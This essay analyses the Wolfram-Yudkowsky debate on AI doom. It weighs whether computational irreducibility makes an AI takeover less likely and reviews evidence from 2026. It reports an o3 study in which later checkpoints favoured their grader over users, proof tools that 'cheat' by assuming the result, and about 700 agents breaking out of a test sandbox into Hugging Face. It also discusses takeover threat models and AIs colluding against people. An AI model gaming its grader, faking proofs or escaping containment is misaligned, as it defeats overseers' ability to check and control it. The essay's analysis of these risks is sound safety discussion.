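Wolfram's position changed most in the first row. In 2023 he mostly treated an AI's goals as something people give it, and by the end of the debate he was discussing how training could produce goals by accident. His own experiments that summer had probably prepared him for this. He didn't change his view on the single scale, and he kept returning to irreducibility.

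He also didn't accept that a highly intelligent AI with an accidental goal would kill everyone. Near the end he advised Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-envelope calculations, since they didn't share intuitions. It's a fair request, because Yudkowsky's confidence depends on several steps that nobody has put reliable numbers on. Yudkowsky dislikes even the phrase "AI risk". According to MIRI (2025), the research institute where he works, his reason is that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. But astronomers could calculate that asteroid's path, and there is no comparable calculation for AI.

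Wolfram said at the end of the debate that he couldn't process much of the discussion in real time, and one listener heard him add that he could be convinced.

### How listeners judged it

Many listeners thought Wolfram had come unprepared. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes being "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour as Wolfram raised objections that Yudkowsky had answered at length in 2008. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky protesting, more or less, that the forest was on fire and Wolfram wanted to start by defining fire. Yudkowsky got some of the blame too, for dwelling on contrived examples and for a style that seldom persuades people who don't already know his ideas.

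Tenobrus was harsher, reporting that Wolfram had called caring about humanity almost spiritual and unscientific. The transcript is milder. Wolfram did call Yudkowsky's remark about the universe getting darker a spiritual kind of statement, but he said this was "not necessarily bad", and he had just told Yudkowsky that he viscerally agreed with the remark.

Another listener defended him against Tenobrus, saying that Wolfram was acting as a scientist, who has to pick apart even a claim he feels like accepting, so his questions were a way of learning and shouldn't be mistaken for his beliefs. Someone replied that a scientist also has to prepare. Before spending four hours in public with a specialist, they argued, you can at least skim the titles and abstracts of that person's main writings, where Wolfram would have found many of his answers. The defender answered that such a rule would mean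 fewer conversations, and that an audience can learn a lot from watching someone meet an argument for the first time. A commenter on the essay agreed, and was impressed enough to put odds on Wolfram changing his mind.

The chapter times support the complaint about preparation. The chapters on goals and alignment, the part of the doom argument to which Wolfram had most to contribute, begin only after two hours and fifty minutes and take up the last third of the recording. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* also describes the conversation as long and rambling, but better than expected, because both men worked hard to understand what the other meant whenever they began to talk past each other.

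Yudkowsky called the debate a fine conversation and said he was glad of the chance to explain what it means to say that something is trying to reach a goal. He added that he would like another conversation with a scientist who takes for granted that it's a big deal whether everyone on Earth is about to die.

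## Whether unpredictability makes an AI takeover less likely

Wolfram's argument from irreducibility to safety has three steps:

1. The world and the AIs in it are computationally irreducible.
2. So no plan runs exactly as its maker intended.
3. So a plan to kill or disempower everyone would probably leave survivors.

The first step is plausible if it means that there is no shortcut for predicting many details of the world, although that is still a conjecture. The second more or less follows, at least for plans long enough to depend on those details. The third doesn't follow, because irreducibility guarantees surprises but doesn't guarantee that they will be big enough to stop the plan. Builders finish houses despite rain, late deliveries and a plumber who quits.

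The third step also conflates killing everyone with disempowering everyone. Survivors would prove that a plan to kill everyone had failed, but an AI could disempower everyone while leaving billions of people alive.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of argument in two blog posts from October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He used the example of a chess game against a far stronger player. You can predict that you will lose, even though you can't predict your opponent's moves. If you could predict them, you would play just as well yourself.

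Suppose you instead play someone who picks moves at random, using the probabilities you would have given to each of the champion's moves. You are exactly as unsure of the next move, but you no longer expect to lose. So your belief that the champion is good at chess must be a belief about how the game will end.

Chess ratings give a player's expected score without using any information about the moves. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half. A gap of 800 points, roughly how far the best programs are above the best humans, gives 0.99. Chess is also hard to calculate. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that on an n-by-n board, the time needed to work out who wins with perfect play grows exponentially with n.

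Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, use chess to make the same point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The example shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it aren't, but it doesn't show that an AI would win. Chess ratings are calculated from huge numbers of games, and there is no record of AI takeovers to calculate one from. Chess players also start with the same pieces, but an AI would start at a disadvantage because people own the power stations it would need. Even a chess program can lose to a good human player if it starts without its queen.

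### Correcting course

An asteroid, one of Wolfram's examples, hits only once. If it killed 90% of eight billion people, 800 million would be left. An agent that could strike repeatedly, killing 90% of the remaining people each time, would leave an average of fewer than one survivor after ten strikes. This calculation shows how much the asteroid example depends on there being one attempt, but it isn't a forecast, because real survivors would be harder to reach each time and would fight back.

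Correction also reduces the need for foresight. Suppose the error in a ship's position starts at one metre and doubles every day. After 30 days without correction, the ship would be about a million kilometres off course. If the navigator checks the position once a day and brings the error back to one metre, the error never exceeds two metres. The navigator doesn't need to predict the currents a month ahead, because the daily checks show where the ship is.

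This works only for an agent that survives its mistakes. An AI whose first attempt fails may not get another, because people can correct course too, most obviously by switching it off.

### Irreducible systems seen from further away

At an online symposium, an audience member raised the irreducibility objection with Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of doom at 50%. Shapira replied, in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, that the same reasoning would also show that humans could never have put tigers in zoos, because the world was too complicated for the plan to work. He said the plan worked because the world has enough pockets of reducibility for engineering. The questioner agreed that these pockets exist, but said that the instability underneath them produces rare, extreme events.

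In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched the 256 simplest cellular automata systematically to see how common such pockets are. For each automaton, they divided the row into blocks of two, three or four cells and chose a way to turn each block into a single black or white cell. Then they looked for a new rule that would work on this coarser row. For every possible starting row, coarsening first and then running the new rule for one step had to give the same result as running the original automaton for as many steps as there are cells in a block and then coarsening.

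Rule 146 is a good example. It makes a new cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is, and from a random start it produces a disordered pattern. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which is easy to predict because a block is black after t steps of Rule 128 if every block within t places of it was black at the start. This shortcut predicts where black blocks will survive, but it loses everything else about the pattern.

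Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which is universal and therefore one of the best candidates for irreducibility. The 16 they couldn't simplify were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Many of the 240 were simple to begin with, and a coarse rule can be as complicated as the original. Still, the result shows that systems with irreducible details are often partly predictable at a larger scale.

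Disempowerment looks like a large-scale fact. Whether people or machines control most of the world's electricity, for example, doesn't depend on what any one person does on a given day. But a few people on a remote island or in a submarine are enough to prevent extinction, and a coarse description of the world would leave them out. Wolfram's "unexpected corners" are therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone than to doubt that it could take control.

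### The people in charge need foresight too

Computational irreducibility also limits anyone trying to control an AI. Wolfram conceded this in 2023 and gave a more concrete account in a livestream that seems to date from 2026. He described the compiler for his programming language, which tries to prove facts about a program before running it. It can often prove that a function will return a list of whole numbers, but there may be no finite proof that the numbers will all be prime. He suspects there is "quite a cliff" between what people can verify and what they have no hope of verifying.

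Engineers can keep software predictable by keeping it small. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It has nearly 9,000 lines of code, and they designed it with the proof in mind. Nobody designs large neural networks that way, and nobody has a specification of good behaviour to check them against.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat unpredictability as part of the danger. In a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and extremely unlikely to match ours. Only the first claim concerns irreducibility. Not knowing what an AI will want is a good reason not to trust it with an army, but it doesn't show that nearly everything it might want would be fatal.

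### The best case for Wolfram's side

An AI is a computer, so it can't jump ahead of an irreducible process either. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times, but an AI couldn't rehearse taking over the world, and any simulation it ran would leave out most of the details. If it knew this, it might judge an early attempt too risky and wait, which would give people time to notice that something was wrong. The benefit shrinks if the AI gains power while it waits, for example because people keep handing it more of the economy to run.

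Several AIs might also check one another. The computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues recommend this approach in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They argue that a system capable of universal computation is too unpredictable for anyone to guarantee that it will share human values. Because they consider some misalignment inevitable, they say people should encourage a mix of AIs with different aims, so that none dominates and people can side with the friendliest ones. They also tested how far humans and other AIs could change chatbots' opinions in discussions.

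The impossibility result is weaker than it sounds. No general method can tell whether any given program will halt, but programmers still write plenty of programs that obviously do. The recommendation doesn't follow from the result either, because a group of unpredictable AIs is itself unpredictable, and nobody can guarantee that they will restrain each other instead of cooperating against us. Shapira's questioner argued less formally for the mixture, suggesting that AI and human goals might become so interwoven that a network of trade-offs would hold a superintelligence back. Shapira replied that people brought dogs and dairy cows along with them but not cockroaches, and are now learning to make milk without cows.

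Third, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's bad behaviour as support for their theory but dismiss its good behaviour as an act. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but calls for specific evidence. They also reject the claim that people will get only one try. They argue that there is a long middle stretch between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft in that stretch because it would be hard to shut down but can't conquer anybody. While AIs are in that stretch, people can find problems and fix them, as OpenAI did with successive versions of GPT.

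Unpredictability is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how the world will end. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. But the doom argument doesn't depend on one particular story, just as a prediction that a chess champion will win doesn't depend on a particular opening. Unpredictability is also a reason to doubt the optimists' forecast, because it's hard to test in advance whether fixes that work on a weak AI will keep working on one that can resist them.

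If the future is this hard to foresee, someone who was 99% sure of doom should be less sure, and so should someone who was 99% sure that doom could not happen. Irreducibility gives no particular reason to favour the second view.

### Two of Wolfram's claims and the evidence of 2026

In 2023 Wolfram said that AIs have no objectives of their own. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions chose the grader's favored behavior more often.

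No company wants a model that puts its grader ahead of its customers, so training seems to have produced this goal by accident. Wolfram could still say the goal came from outside, because the training rewarded whatever pleased the grader. But he has encountered a milder case himself. In the livestream about verification, he complained that AI tools for turning human proofs into computer-checkable ones have a "nasty habit of cheating". One trick is to add an axiom that amounts to assuming the result.

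His claim that no useful sandbox is perfect has held up much better. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test. That so many of them worked together also counts against relying on AIs to check one another.

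None of this shows that an AI would try to kill everyone, or that it could. Siding with a grader in an experiment is very different from having a plan for the world, and METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. People were able to investigate afterwards, as Barnett and colleagues would expect in the long middle stretch. Yudkowsky would expect accidental goals and failed containment before something worse. Both theories predict roughly what happened, so it gives little reason to prefer either one. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed one sceptic who had considered the year's rogue-agent incidents and still thought the doomers were wrong.

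### What Wolfram has said since the debate

Wolfram has kept talking about AI in public, but mostly about what it can do and how to use it. In his livestream of 31 October 2025, he doubted that spending a trillion dollars would produce an "AGI miracle", in which AI suddenly does everything humans do. He compared the AI companies' pitch to an old story about a man who persuades a king to pay him to teach a horse to read and keeps asking for a few more years. He expected more breakthroughs, perhaps in robotics, but not one that would let AI do all of mathematics and science at once. He said the main obstacle was computational irreducibility, and that systems that compute more are harder to train because it's difficult to tell how a small adjustment will change the result.

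In 2023, irreducibility was supposed to disrupt a powerful AI's plans, but now it was supposed to keep AI from becoming that powerful. This would be more reassuring if it were true, since the doom argument depends on a superintelligence. But AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and irreducibility never established which questions were out of reach. An AI can also pass heavy computation to other software, such as Wolfram's.

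Some of Wolfram's other remarks fit the doom argument fairly well. In *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), he said that intelligence is "most definitely" a computational process that happens to run on biology, and compared it to the old idea of a soul that can exist without a body. If so, biology is no barrier to building a superintelligence. He also thought an immortal mind in digital hardware might have very different priorities from a mortal one, even if it began as a copy of a person.

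Wolfram's most direct comment on doom since the debate seems to be a passing remark in the livestream on verification. He said that much of the "doom thinking" about AI was the same in the 1960s and has now come back, perhaps with the technology "much more real". His history is fair, but a worry that was premature in the 1960s may still be right now that the machines exist.

His recent work has been on other subjects. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Podcasts, Discussions & Interviews* lists 2025 appearances on space and time, complexity and blockchain, though he also visited a summer school on real-world risk that July. Wolfram (2026) discusses AI's effect on mathematicians in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*

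One listener's forecast allows a rough check on whether the debate changed Wolfram's mind. In a comment under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, the listener gave a 20% chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose allowing ambitious frontier AI research to continue, and a 6% chance that he would become more optimistic, leaving 74% for his staying silent or non-committal. The listener thought 20% was far higher than the chance for most people of Wolfram's age and standing, because he had taken the arguments seriously, and would have raised it to 50% if he had a record of campaigning on public issues.

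The 18 months ran out around May 2026, and Wolfram doesn't appear to have come out against frontier research by then or since. His doubts about an AGI miracle were about how far the technology would go. You could count them as optimism, though he didn't say that a superintelligence would be safe. The most likely of the three outcomes probably happened. The commenter also guessed, at 88%, that Wolfram would side with the doomers if someone forced him to choose and gave him plenty of time to think, but nobody has forced him to choose.
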